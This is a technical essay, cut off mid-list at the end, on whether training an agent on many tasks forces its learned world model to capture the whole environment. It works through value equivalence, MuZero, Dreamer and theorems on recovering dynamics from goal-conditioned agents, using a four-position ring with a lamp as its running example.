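# Does training on many tasks make a narrow world model broad?

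## What a world model is and how it can be narrow

A world model is a learned predictor of what happens next in an environment, given the current state and an action. An AI agent can plan with one by running candidate actions through it and taking the action with the best predicted result. The idea comes from control engineering and from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical score. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces how the term has since spread to video generators and other systems that predict the future without choosing any actions, but the older sense is the useful one for questions about planning.

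World models differ in how much of the environment they capture. Some are built to predict everything the agent can observe. Others capture only what bears on the agent's reward. The best-known of these is DeepMind's MuZero, which in 2019 reached superhuman play in Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules. Such a model can support excellent play and still be wrong about anything that never affected the score. Whether it stays this narrow when the same agent trains on many tasks matters for AI safety, because one argument for building single-purpose systems is that they learn little outside their purpose.

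### A ring with a lamp

An environment small enough to write out in full can illustrate the terms. An agent stands on one of four positions arranged in a ring, numbered 0 to 3, and can see a lamp that is either lit or dark. A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment, so there are eight states. The agent has two actions: stepping clockwise to the next position, and flipping the lamp with a switch that works from any position. Each action fails with probability 0.1, in which case nothing changes. The lamp doesn't affect movement.

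The dynamics, written p(s′ | s, a), give the probability of each next state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. If the agent steps from position 2 with the lamp dark, it moves to position 3 with probability 0.9 and stays where it is with probability 0.1, and the lamp stays dark either way. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each state. The reward is the number the agent receives at each moment; suppose it is 1 at position 0 and 0 elsewhere. A policy's value function gives the expected sum of future rewards from each state when the agent follows that policy, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ, here 0.9, for every moment of delay.

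The best policy under this reward is to step until the agent reaches position 0 and then keep pressing the switch, since pressing keeps the agent where it is. Position 0 is worth 10 (the sum 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on), position 3 is worth 8.90, position 2 7.92, and position 1 7.05. None of these values depends on whether the lamp is lit.

### Value equivalence

Planning algorithms of the kind at issue compute values by repeating one step, the Bellman update. For a policy π it takes any provisional estimate v and replaces it with

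T_π v(s) = the average of r(s, a) + γ v(s′),

where r(s, a) is the reward, the policy supplies the action a and the dynamics supply the next state s′. Repeated often enough, the update turns any starting estimate into the policy's true value function. The dynamics enter the calculation nowhere else, and Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a definition on that fact. Two models are value equivalent with respect to a set of policies and a set of functions if the Bellman update gives the same result under both models, for every policy and every function in the sets. A value-equivalent model is one that passes this test against the true environment. No model passes it in the abstract, only for a stated list of policies and functions, and the longer the list, the fewer models pass.

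On the ring, take the functions that depend on position alone, which include the value function worked out above. The average of v(s′) then depends only on where the agent ends up, and the fate of the lamp drops out of the formula. A complete model has to give, for each of the eight states, the chance that the lamp is lit after a press, after a successful step and after a failed step. That makes twenty-four numbers, and a reward for position constrains none of them. A model in which the switch is dead passes the test. So does a model in which the lamp flickers at random, and so does one in which stepping lights it. All of them yield 10, 8.90, 7.92 and 7.05, and all of them recommend the same behaviour. (They do have to get one thing right about the switch, namely that pressing it does not move the agent.)

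There is an exact condition for this freedom. Suppose the state splits into two parts, and the value of every policy under consideration depends only on the first. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) showed that a model can then assign arbitrary dynamics to the second part and still give the correct value function for each of those policies, a weaker requirement that the paper calls proper value equivalence. With a reward for position, a model can therefore leave out the lamp only if none of the policies it is used to evaluate react to the lamp. For example, the policy "step when the lamp is lit, press when it is dark", starting at position 0 in the dark, has a true value of 3.73, because the lamp soon lights and the agent then walks round and round the ring. The dead-switch model gives this policy a value of 10, because in that model the agent presses at position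 0 forever.

A model can also be narrow without leaving out a variable. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a maze with a single goal, where the best achievable value of a square is the discount factor γ raised to the power of the square's distance from the goal. An action's value then shows whether the action brings the agent closer to the goal, but not which of two equally distant squares it leads to. A model could swap those two squares in its predictions and still get the value of every action right.

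### What MuZero and Dreamer learn to predict

MuZero has three parts, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, train together. A representation function turns past observations into a hidden state, a list of numbers inside the network. A dynamics function takes a hidden state and a hypothetical action and returns a reward and the next hidden state. A prediction function reads a policy and a value off each hidden state. During training the program takes a stretch of real play and runs the model forward along the actions that the agent actually took, five steps at a time in the published experiments. At each step the loss, the quantity that training reduces, adds up three errors:

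- the predicted reward against the reward that the agent received;
- the predicted value against the rewards that followed over the next several moves, plus the search's own estimate of what came after them (in board games, against the final result);
- the predicted policy against the distribution of moves that MuZero's tree search settled on.

The only other term in the loss is a standard penalty on large network weights. Schrittwieser and colleagues state that the hidden state does not have to match the environment's true state or contain enough information to reconstruct the observation. The 2020 paper on value equivalence lists MuZero among the methods that the principle explains. The 2021 paper shows that, under mild assumptions, reducing MuZero's loss also reduces an upper bound on the error in proper value equivalence.

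On the ring, with a reward for position, a well-trained MuZero agent's three training targets would contain no information about the lamp. Its model might still represent the lamp, because the lamp is part of the observation that goes into the representation function, and the network could retain it by accident. Value equivalence only specifies which errors a model may make, so experiments are needed to find out which ones a trained network does make.

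*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes the third version of Dreamer, a family of agents that learn by practising inside their own world model. The model compresses each observation into an internal state. From that state, it predicts the reward and whether the episode continues, and reconstructs the observation. Two further loss terms compare the internal state the model predicted with the one it computes once the next observation arrives. One trains the predictor, and the other, at a tenth of the weight, trains the internal states to be easier to predict.

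Dreamer differs from MuZero here because it also trains on a reconstruction loss, which penalizes the model for leaving out the lamp when it is visible, whatever the reward. Hafner and colleagues tested how much their agent relies on this loss by stopping either the reward and value signals or the reconstruction signal from shaping the internal state on 14 tasks. Performance depended mostly on reconstruction. Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026) write in *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models* that the internal states of models like MuZero may depend fully on the training rewards, and those of Dreamer only partially.

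Dreamer's breadth also has limits. A reconstruction loss gives more weight to things that fill more of the image, so an error in a lamp that fills a few pixels adds little to the loss. Not every Dreamer model uses a reconstruction loss, and *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) replaces it with a latent prediction loss, which trains the model to predict its own next internal state.

### Measuring narrowness

A world model is narrow to the degree that it fails to predict things its training rewards did not depend on. This is hard to measure by inspecting the network when its hidden states have no fixed meaning, but it can be tested from behaviour alone. The tester gives the agent a new reward function, lets it replan with the model it already has, and compares the reward it obtains with the maximum possible.

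Suppose the new reward on the ring is 1 for every moment the lamp is lit, and the lamp starts dark. An agent with the true dynamics presses the switch until the lamp lights, then stops pressing, and earns 8.90. With the dead-switch model, every action looks equally useless, and an agent that picks at random earns 4.45. With the model in which stepping lights the lamp, the agent steps forever in the dark and earns nothing. All three models were flawless on the old reward, so performance on the old task could not have distinguished them.

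Published tests use variations of this pattern. In WorldTest, the protocol of *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025), the agent first explores without reward and then receives an objective in an altered version of the environment. Tamassia and colleagues keep the environment the same, swap the reward function and replan by tree search without further learning. Swapping the reward is difficult in practice because the planner must evaluate the new reward inside the model, and neither MuZero's hidden state nor Dreamer's has a labelled variable for whether the lamp is lit. The usual remedy is to train a new reward predictor on fresh or relabelled data. Tamassia and colleagues instead have the model predict a few named properties, such as the agent's coordinates, and compute every reward from those. Without a remedy of this kind, a failed test is ambiguous, because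 the model may have lost the information about the lamp or may still contain it in a form that the new reward cannot use.

The training data can create a worse ambiguity. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) trained several families of world model on expert demonstrations of four standard tasks and tested them on eight variants with the same dynamics but different goals. In one of the standard tasks, Push-T, the agent pushes a block to a target, so a demonstrator who is far from the block nearly always moves towards it. A model trained on these demonstrations did badly on Avoid-T, where the agent has to avoid the block, although each position and each movement had appeared separately in training. When the data pair a state with only one action, a model can ignore the action and still fit the data, by learning what the demonstrator does next instead of what the action does.

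These failures are unrelated to reward. They occurred in models that predict pixels, models that predict internal states, and even predictors given the true state. The same would happen on the ring if the only recordings came from an agent that pressed the switch only at position 0, because no model, reconstructing or not, would have direct evidence about pressing it at position 2. A model can therefore score badly under a new reward because the loss did not require it to learn the relevant information, because the data did not contain that information, or both. Only the part due to the loss is narrowness as defined above, so an experiment meant to isolate narrowness needs data covering the relevant states and actions.

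### More policies, more rewards, more environments

"Training on many tasks" can mean several different changes, with different effects on a model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) distinguishes two of them in its notation, a change of environment and a change of task. The dynamics, p(s′ | s, a, e), depend on the environment e, while the task g selects the reward and does not affect the dynamics.

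Training on more policies means keeping the reward and the environment fixed while requiring correct values for more ways of behaving. This can bring in a new variable without a new reward, as the policy that steps when the lamp is lit shows. MuZero falls short of its own standard here. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained dozens of MuZero agents on two simple control problems and the Atari game Breakout, then compared the values that the learned models predicted with the true ones. The errors grew as the evaluated policy differed more from the policy that had gathered the data.

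Each reward added to an environment brings its own value functions, which the model must get right. Rewarding the agent for a lit lamp makes the switch matter. Rewarding it for standing on position 2 as well as position 0 adds a task but teaches the model nothing about the lamp, so we can learn little from the number of rewards without knowing what they depend on. An agent that receives its reward function as an input, in the form of a goal, is called goal-conditioned.

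Adding environments means varying the dynamics, such as by using rings with five or fifty positions, or rings where actions fail half the time. The agent then has to work out from experience which ring it is on. But if the reward always depends only on position, training on a thousand rings won't make the agent model the lamp any more than training on one did. Conversely, an agent with a perfect model of one ring, including its lamp, may predict badly on another ring where actions fail more often.

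There are three views on whether training on many tasks makes a narrow world model broad. Richens, Abel and colleagues (*General agents contain world models*, 2025) and Letcher and colleagues argue that an agent that performs well across a rich enough set of goals must contain an accurate model of the environment's dynamics, even if nobody designed it to have one. The 2021 results of Grimm and colleagues support the opposite view, that a model can serve a large family of tasks perfectly and still be wrong about anything none of them depends on. Vakalis (*What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, 2026) argues that the outcome depends on the training signals, and that extra rewards add only what reconstruction, memory or inference over time has not already supplied.

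## The case that training on many tasks forces a full model

Each task added to an agent's training requires its model to be accurate about something more. With enough varied tasks, a model that began narrow might have to become accurate about the whole environment. Two theorems make this argument precise. One shows how many wrong models remain acceptable as tasks accumulate, and the other shows how to recover the environment's dynamics from a successful agent's choices.

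### Counting the models that remain

Grimm and colleagues proved in 2020 that adding a policy or function to the lists that define value equivalence either shrinks the set of value-equivalent models or leaves it unchanged. The true model always stays in the set because it gives the correct Bellman update for every policy and function. Once the lists cover all policies and all functions, only the true model is left, if the agent's network can represent it. If the network is too small, any model the agent learns will get some updates wrong.

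A short list of functions and policies can be enough. A model that gives the correct update for two functions also gives it for any weighted sum of them, so a new function rules out more models only if it isn't a weighted sum of the old ones. Policies are similar. On the ring, a model that is right about "always press" and "always step" is right about every mixture of the two, including mixtures that vary from state to state, so adding other policies rules out no more models.

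From these facts Grimm and colleagues derived a bound on the number of independent quantities in the transition probabilities that the requirements leave free. For |S| states, |A| actions, m independent policies and k independent functions, and with the rewards already known, that number is at most

|S|(|S||A| − mk).

The numbers of policies and functions multiply here because each function gives information about every action the policies cover. The ring has 8 states and 2 actions, so the bound is 8(16 − mk). With both policies on the list, it becomes 16(8 − k), which falls from 128 with no functions to 0 with eight. With "always press" alone, it never falls below 64, because information about pressing doesn't reveal what stepping does.

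The bound is loose, even at k = 0. A full table of the ring's dynamics has 16 rows, one for each pair of state and action, with eight probabilities in each. Each row sums to one, so seven of its probabilities determine the eighth, and the table has 16 × 7 = 112 free numbers rather than the 128 the bound allows. The same paper gives the count of 112 for the case without requirements. The bound is loose because it counts constant functions like any others. A function with the same value in every state has the same average whatever the model predicts, so it rules out nothing. If the k functions are independent of the constant function and of one another, at most 16(7 − k) free numbers remain, and seven functions are enough to fix the model.

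Even this is only an upper bound, because probabilities cannot be negative. There are three independent non-constant functions of position alone, so the bound is 64, but the actual number of free quantities is 24, as counted in the previous section. The agent never moves more than one position at a time, so a model with the right probability for each position must assign zero to every state out of reach, which leaves only the lamp's next state undetermined.

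Each new reward adds its value functions to the list. Suppose we evaluate the same policy under seven rewards, each giving 1 in a different one of the ring's eight states. The seven resulting value functions are independent of one another and of the constant function. A model that gives the correct update for all seven, for both pressing and stepping, is therefore the true model, including the lamp, so seven very simple tasks would be enough to remove all the narrowness.

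This number is encouraging for the view that many tasks force a full model, but seven rewards for position would still leave all 24 numbers undetermined. The number of tasks needed also grows with the number of states, and a video game or a house has far too many states for anyone to write a reward for each. One task may supply more than one function, though. Grimm and colleagues compared MuZero with four related methods and found that only MuZero trains on both many policies and many functions, because its targets include the components of its policy and a value split into bins. They conjectured that this might come close to covering what planning in complex environments needs.

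### Recovering the dynamics from an agent's choices

The counting argument requires that the agent has an explicit model and has trained it until its errors on the listed functions are zero. Richens and colleagues assume neither. They consider a goal-conditioned agent in a finite, fully observable environment with fixed dynamics, where every state is reachable from every other. The ring meets these conditions. (An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt covers agents that adapt to changed environments.)

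A goal in the framework is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "get to position 2 with the lamp dark, press the switch, and have the lamp lit at the next moment", or a choice between several such sequences. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. An agent has failure rate δ up to depth n if its chance of success on every goal of depth n or less is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance. The theorem is that any such agent's policy determines the transition probabilities to within an error that shrinks as n grows.

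The proof is a procedure for extracting them. Suppose we want to know the probability that a press at position 2 in the dark lights the lamp, which on the ring is 0.9. We offer the agent an either-or goal. It can open with a press and then try the switch ten times at position 2 in the dark, with at most k of the tries lighting the lamp. Or it can open with a step and make the same ten tries, with more than k lighting the lamp. The opening move only commits the agent to one of the two branches. Between tries it has to turn the lamp off and return to position 2, which it can always do because there is no deadline. The number of tries that light the lamp then has the same distribution as the number of heads in ten tosses of a weighted coin, and nothing the agent does after its opening move can improve its odds.

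For k = 8, the chance of more than eight successes is 0.74, so a competent agent opens with a step. For k = 9, the second branch requires ten successes out of ten, which has a chance of 0.35, so a competent agent opens with a press. The opening move changes at k = 9, and dividing by the ten tries gives an estimate of 0.9. The general procedure is to raise k until the opening move changes, then divide that k by the number of tries. This requires no access to the agent's internals. An agent that planned with the dead-switch model from the previous section would choose "at most 0 successes" at the start, and its chance of succeeding would be one in ten billion.

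An imperfect agent may change its preference a little early or late, because it can pick the worse branch whenever the two chances are close. Richens and colleagues bound the resulting error in the estimate P̂ of a transition probability P by

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Here n is the goal depth, and a goal with N tries has depth 2N + 1. For P = 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, the bound is about 0.11 at depth 50 (roughly 25 tries) and about 0.03 at depth 500. For the lamp, with P = 0.9, the bounds at the same depths are 0.06 and 0.02. Greater depth can make up for a high failure rate. If an agent achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate at depth 500, its policy still determines a probability of 0.5 to within 0.10.

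For these goals, a depth of 500 is less demanding than it sounds. One of the two branches always has at least an even chance of success, however many tries there are, so the agent mostly has to pick the right branch and keep returning for the next try.

The bound is weaker for rare events. If an outcome has probability 0.01, the permitted error at depth 50 is 0.02, twice the probability, so an agent could stay within that error while treating the outcome as impossible. At any finite depth, the theorem therefore guarantees a model only of the common transitions.

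### Why the goals must have several steps

Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent pursuing only immediate goals, which concern just the next state, need not have learned any transition probabilities. Such an agent only has to rank its actions. If the lamp is off and the goal is to have it lit at the next moment, the agent has to prefer pressing to stepping, whether a press works nine times in ten or one time in ten. Their proof uses environments in which all actions have the same effects. Every ranking is then optimal, so the agent's ranking gives no information about those effects. The size of a probability matters only when the goal is a sequence of sub-goals, because the agent then has to weigh one course of action against another.

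A single long-term reward falls in between. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) shows that an optimal policy for one reward contains information about the environment equal to the number of states times the logarithm of the number of actions. On the ring that is 8 bits, one yes-or-no choice in each of the eight states, which is very little information about 112 probabilities. The calculation covers only the policy, and an agent like MuZero also outputs values, which carry more information. Still, it shows why the argument requires many goals and why a single goal would not be enough, however well the agent achieves it.

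### Tests on trained agents

Richens and colleagues tried the extraction on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. They gave agents between 500 and 10,000 steps of experience under random actions, with ten agents for each amount. They then recovered the probabilities with a simplified procedure that compares a run of successes with a run of failures. The mean error in the recovered probabilities was 0.171 with 500 steps and goals of depth 10, and 0.031 with 10,000 steps and depths of 200 or more.

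Most of this improvement came from experience. For the agents with 500 steps, raising the depth from 10 to 600 only reduced the error to 0.155. An agent with 10,000 steps had tried each of the 100 state-action pairs about 100 times on average, and even 100 observations typically leave an error of about 0.03 when estimating a probability of 0.2. The procedure seems to have extracted about as much as the agents could have learned.

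In practice, the extraction also worked when the agents' average failure rate was low, even though the theorem guaranteed nothing for these agents. Every agent failed completely on some goals at every depth, so no bound below 1 on the failure rate held for all goals. The average error still fell with depth at the rate the theorem gives for the worst case.

But the agents in this test were model-based. Each estimated transition probabilities from its random experience and used them to plan, and none trained on goals. The experiment therefore confirms that the procedure can find a model in an agent that has one, but it gives no evidence that training on many goals produces a model.

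Letcher and colleagues come closer to that question because their agents were model-free. The agents learned the value of each action for each goal and were not trained to predict the next state. The researchers used a method called P-learning to recover the dynamics from these action values in several environments. The recovered models were accurate even with sets of goals that fell far short of what the researchers' theorems require, and better agents tended to have more accurate models. This is the best direct evidence for the view, although it concerns agents that learn action values in fully observed environments.

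Both lines of work find the information in the agent's outputs. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that their theorem doesn't prove that an agent uses the encoded model to plan. For instance, the theorem would hold for MuZero even if all the information about the lamp were in the prediction function and none in the dynamics function.

### Random behaviour and hidden states

The original theorem assumes an agent that never randomizes and sees everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. For agents that randomize, the result requires a failure rate below one half. An agent that tossed a fair coin between the two branches of every either-or goal would always get at least half of the best achievable success rate, but its choices would reveal nothing about the environment. Below one half, the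 error bound still shrinks with the square root of the number of tries, but it is larger than in the original theorem. With P = 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, the new bound is about 0.19 for 25 tries and 0.05 for 250.

The extension to hidden states is stranger because it holds even when every state looks the same to the agent, which seems to imply that the agent knows something it could never observe. Cifuentes explains that the goals still refer to the true states, so an agent that succeeds at them has to pick the likelier branch, even though it may never find out whether it succeeded. After its first move, the agent can act at random, since there is no deadline and it will eventually reach the right state. The result might not hold if the agent were penalized for taking too long. It would also fail if the goals referred only to what the agent observes, because when every state looks alike,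 an agent can be optimal on all such goals without any information about the dynamics.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, uses goals of this second kind, which are closer to what a real agent could train on. When the agent has only partial observations, different hidden dynamics can produce the same observable behaviour, so we can no longer tell from the agent's success which dynamics are the true ones. But to succeed, the agent must have a memory that distinguishes any two histories that call for opposite, confident bets about future observations. Nayebi recovers the probabilities of those observations by having the agent choose between a bet on the observation and a lottery with known odds, and varying the odds. This gives a model of what the agent will see, which may be all a planner needs, but is less than the full dynamics.

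### From success on goals to training on tasks

The theorems start from an agent that succeeds, rather than one that has trained on many tasks, and draw conclusions about the information in its policy. Richens and colleagues link the two by arguing that an agent can keep its failures low across a variety of training tasks only by learning an implicit world model, which could then support tasks it never trained on. This argument depends on how varied the training tasks are. Their theorem assumes a bounded failure rate on every composite goal up to depth n. Together these goals mention every state and every action, and their number, as Cifuentes notes, grows doubly exponentially with depth. No training programme covers all of them, so an agent does not meet the assumption just by having trained on many tasks.

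The proof in the original paper uses only a tiny part of the family, about n simple goals, but that is the number needed for a single transition probability. The ring has 8 × 2 × 8 = 128 of these, counting the impossible ones, so a procedure with 25 tries per goal needs about 3,200 goals to recover the whole table. The goals are also less simple than they sound, because "at most k of 25 tries" covers millions of possible orders of success and failure when written out as sequences of sub-goals. Cifuentes fixed this second problem by using goals with just two sequences, a run of successes or a run of failures, and obtained an error that shrinks faster than in the original theorem.

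The reply is right that a fairly short list of goals is enough. But it has to be a specific list that includes goals for every transition, and the usual sets of training tasks are very different from that.

Requiring success on average instead of on every goal might help, as the experiment also suggests. Nayebi proved a version of the theorem on this weaker assumption. If the agent's average failure rate over the list is low, the average error in the recovered probabilities is low too. On the ring, however, the average hides the kind of error at issue. The dead-switch model is wrong about 16 of the 128 transition probabilities, those for the lamp changing or staying the same after a press in each of the eight states. An agent that chooses its branches by this model and carries them out competently fails on most of the goals about those 16 probabilities and on none of the others. Its average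 failure rate is therefore only about 0.1, even though its model is wrong about everything the switch does.

In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) object to the stronger assumption. They proved that for any failure rate below 1, a less-than-optimal agent that bases its choices only on the goal and the current state will exceed that rate on some goal, possibly a very deep one. Small shortfalls compound, so an agent with 99% of the best chance of success on each of 100 successive sub-goals has 37% of the best chance on the whole sequence. This doesn't contradict Richens and colleagues, who fix a maximum depth in advance, but it makes a uniform standard of success look unrealistic for long goals.

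Lu and colleagues replace it with a guarantee for one transition at a time. If an agent does well on goals that isolate a transition, its policy determines that transition's probability with an error of about 0.04 at depth 50, for P = 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1. The guarantee doesn't cover transitions where the agent does poorly on those goals. In a maze with 625 states, they placed a key and a door at transitions that had passed their test, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed it. The agent took near-optimal routes to the key and the door, but often got stuck in loops on the way to the pen and paper. The test uses the true probability to decide which transitions pass, which partly explains the low errors among those that pass, but doesn't as easily explain the agent's uneven competence in the maze.

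*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about actions. If an agent does well on tasks that involve planning over only the actions suited to its intended effects, its policy encodes an accurate model of just those actions.

These later results keep the core of the argument but limit its conclusion to what the tasks test. Nayebi notes that, in general, no theorem of this type can show that an agent must distinguish states that its goals never test. Movement on the ring doesn't depend on the lamp, so the four positions form a small separate environment, and the theorem of Richens and colleagues applies to it. An agent that succeeds at enough multi-step goals about position must have a policy that encodes how stepping works, including how often a step fails, but it may still have no information about what the switch does to the lamp.

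## The case that a model can serve many tasks and stay narrow

On the opposing view, the case of the lamp generalizes. Even with thousands of tasks, there can be a part of the environment that affects none of their rewards, and a model that is wrong only about that part will serve all of them. If so, a model's breadth depends less on the number of tasks than on which features of the environment affect the rewards, directly or through other features.

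### One reward and every policy

The set of value-equivalent models shrinks to the true model as policies and functions are added, but only if some policies are paired with functions other than their own value functions. Proper value equivalence drops those pairings and requires a model to match only each policy's own value function. Grimm and colleagues showed in 2021 that more than one model can meet this requirement, even when it covers every possible policy.

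For example, suppose a step on the ring occasionally drops the agent into one of two pits, which have no exit and no reward. Every policy is worth 0 in either pit, so a model can swap the two without changing any policy's value. Letcher and colleagues proved the stronger result that, with four or more states, some environments can't be identified using any single reward, even from the action values of every policy at every discount factor.

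These errors don't harm planning for that reward. A model that assigns every policy its true value also ranks the policies correctly, so its top-ranked policy is the best one in the environment. Grimm and colleagues proved that the values only need to be correct for deterministic policies, which never randomize. The guarantee fails if the set of policies with correct values leaves out even one deterministic policy, because that policy might be the only optimal one.

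In the original ring, which has no pits, "every policy" is a demanding condition because it includes policies that react to the lamp. Their values under a reward for position 0 are enough to determine the entire model, including the lamp.

A model that only has to give the right values for a few policies can even be wrong about movement. For example, in one such model, a step from position 2 jumps straight to position 0 with probability 0.42 and otherwise fails. When the reward is for position 0, this model gives the right values for "always step", "always press" and the best policy, because the chance of arriving early exactly offsets the greater risk of delay. A policy that stops at position 3 would expose the error. Grimm and colleagues found similar errors when they trained models for proper value equivalence in a gridworld with four rooms. One model included diagonal moves, which the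 real grid doesn't allow.

They also trained 120 randomly initialized models under each of several requirements in this gridworld. As the requirement weakened from correct one-step updates to correct values alone, the trained models differed more from one another, and a wider range of models planned optimally. When the researchers limited the models' capacity, requiring correct values only for deterministic policies led to better plans than requiring them for all policies, so narrowness can be an advantage for a small network.

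### What another reward adds

For a fixed policy, let P be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state in one step. The value function satisfies v = r + γPv, and solving for v gives

v = (I − γP)⁻¹ r,

where I is the identity matrix. Each entry of (I − γP)⁻¹ is the expected number of visits to one state when starting from another, with later visits discounted. A reward paid only in one state therefore reveals one column of this table. If the rewards span all functions of the state, meaning that every function is a weighted sum of them, their values reveal the whole table, and inverting it gives P.

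Most families of rewards don't span all functions. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) studies families in which every reward is a weighted sum of the same few features. For example, an animal's hunger and thirst change how much food and water matter to it, while the world stays the same. The value of a policy is then the same weighted sum of its successor features, which are the expected discounted totals of each feature under that policy. An agent that has learned these totals can evaluate the policy under any new weights without predicting next states.

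On the ring, let the four features be "the agent is at position 0", "at position 1" and so on. For "always step", starting at position 0, the successor features are 2.95, 2.63, 2.34 and 2.08. If a new task gives a reward of 1 at position 0 and 3 at position 2, the policy's value is 2.95 + 3 × 2.34 = 9.97. There are infinitely many such tasks, one for every choice of four reward weights, and none of them involves the lamp. The dead-switch model gives an optimal plan for every one, since movement doesn't depend on the lamp.

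By the earlier count, seven independent rewards are enough to determine the ring's whole model. Rewards for position supply only three of the seven, however many are used. A reward for a lit lamp supplies a fourth, and rewards for combinations, such as a lit lamp at position 1, supply the other three.

If a model has correct values for all seven rewards under both "always step" and "always press", the formula recovers the full table for each action. On this ring, we could even leave out the combinations. Each action changes either the position or the lamp but never both, so if the model's probabilities are non-negative, correct values for the three position rewards and the lamp reward are enough to determine the table.

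A single reward that depends on the lamp thus adds a constraint on the model that a thousand rewards based on position could not. Vakalis describes this difference in terms of rank, since a family of scalar values can impose several independent constraints on a model, and value equivalence for a single reward is the rank-one case.

### A lamp that opens a door

So far the lamp has had no effect on anything else, so it has been easy to ignore. Now suppose there is a door between positions 3 and 0 that is open only while the lamp is lit. The reward is still 1 at position 0 and 0 everywhere else.

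The lamp now affects the value of a position. From position 3 with the lamp lit, the best policy is worth 8.90 as before. With the lamp dark, the agent must press the switch first, and the value falls to 7.92. In the dead-switch model the door would never open, so position 3 in the dark would be worth 0. A model that serves this reward must represent the lamp, although the reward function doesn't include it.

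Vakalis defines the task closure of a family of tasks as the smallest set of variables needed to make every prediction the tasks require. For position rewards, the closure on the original ring is position alone, but on the ring with the door it also includes the lamp. Narrowness therefore has to be judged against the closure rather than the list of rewarded variables, and one causal link can make the closure much larger.

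The choice of policies matters here too. Under "always press" the agent never reaches the door, and under "always step" the lamp never changes, so the dead-switch model would give correct values for every position reward under both policies, even with the door in place. To expose the model's error, we need a policy that presses and then steps. The best policy for reaching position 0 from position 3 in the dark does this, so an agent trained on that goal would come across the error.

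### Each policy comes with its own reward

The calculation with seven rewards checked each reward under both policies, but in ordinary training, an agent with K tasks learns one policy for each and usually evaluates that policy only under the reward it was trained for. This gives K matched pairs instead of every combination of policy and reward. *Self-Consistent Models and Values* (2021) likewise describes a value-equivalent model as one whose updates must agree with the environment's when applied to the agent's own value function.

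Each matched pair provides one equation per state. The ring's dynamics have 14 free numbers per state, seven for each action. Seven tasks with matched policies therefore provide at most half of the equations needed, and it would take at least 14 tasks to fix the model from the equations alone. (As before, the fact that probabilities cannot be negative may reduce this number.)

A model can give the correct values for two policies on the original ring and still be wrong about what pressing the switch does to a lit lamp, even though one of the tasks is entirely about the lamp. In the first task, the agent walks to position 0 and presses the switch there to stay put. In the second, it earns a reward while the lamp is lit, so it presses the switch only when the lamp is off and steps otherwise. The first policy does press the switch while the lamp is lit, at position 0, but its reward doesn't depend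 on what happens to the lamp.

This gap closes if the agent also learns accurate values for the actions its policy doesn't choose. In the second task, pressing a lit lamp once and then following the best policy is worth 9.11, compared with 10 for stepping, and that difference contains the missing information. Letcher and colleagues proved that matched pairs are then generally enough to determine the dynamics. This holds for all but a finite number of discount factors if the rewards span all functions of the state and the agent's values are exact for every action. In one of their exceptions, an environment with three states, the method fails only when the discount factor γ is exactly 1/√2.

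Successor features offer another way to evaluate unmatched pairs of policy and reward. Barreto and colleagues store the feature totals of each old policy, use them to evaluate all of the policies under a new reward, and take the action with the highest estimated value under any of them. If the values are exact, the resulting policy is at least as good as every stored policy. The method can evaluate any stored policy under any reward built from the chosen features, but it doesn't add features that were left out.

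MuZero is closer to the matched case. The bound that Grimm and colleagues derived from its loss applies only to the agent's current policy. They stored past policies and their values, added a loss term for them, and found a small but significant improvement in the median score across 57 Atari games. The agent evidently benefited from a model that was accurate for more policies, even with no new reward.

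### Models that are minimal by design

The results so far allow a narrow model but give no reason to want one. In *Minimal Value-Equivalent Partial Models for Scalable and Robust Planning*, Alver and Precup (2023) argue that an agent that learns throughout its life in a large environment should model only what its tasks require. They describe a state as a list of features and define a partial model as one that covers only some of them. They call a partial model value equivalent if planning with it produces a policy that is optimal in the real environment, and minimal if it contains only the features needed for that.

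In their example, a squirrel has to cross a grid to reach a nut. A hawk patrols one row at five times the squirrel's speed, and bushes along the way offer shelter. The squirrel can also observe a cloud, the wind and the weather. The minimal model keeps only the squirrel's position, the hawk's position and the hawk's direction.

By definition, planning with such a model loses no performance if the model is exact. Its advantages are that it takes less data to learn and less computation to plan with. One round of value iteration, a standard planning method, takes time proportional to the square of the number of states the model distinguishes, and the amount of data in Alver and Precup's bound grows in direct proportion to that number. Removing the lamp from the ring would cut the computation to a quarter and the data to half. Alver and Precup also bound the loss from planning with a model estimated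 from limited data, and this bound is smaller when the model has fewer states and fewer policies. In the squirrel's world, minimal models took fewer samples to learn and less time to plan with than complete ones, as expected from the theory.

A second set of experiments tested agents that had to find the relevant features themselves. The agent had to reach a goal in the top room of a two-room grid while coloured balls moved around in the bottom room, where they could not affect it. Alver and Precup compared three agents:

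- one whose internal state was shaped by both the value function and the model's predictions;
- one whose internal state was shaped by the value function alone;
- one trained like the second, but in four versions of the grid with balls of different colours.

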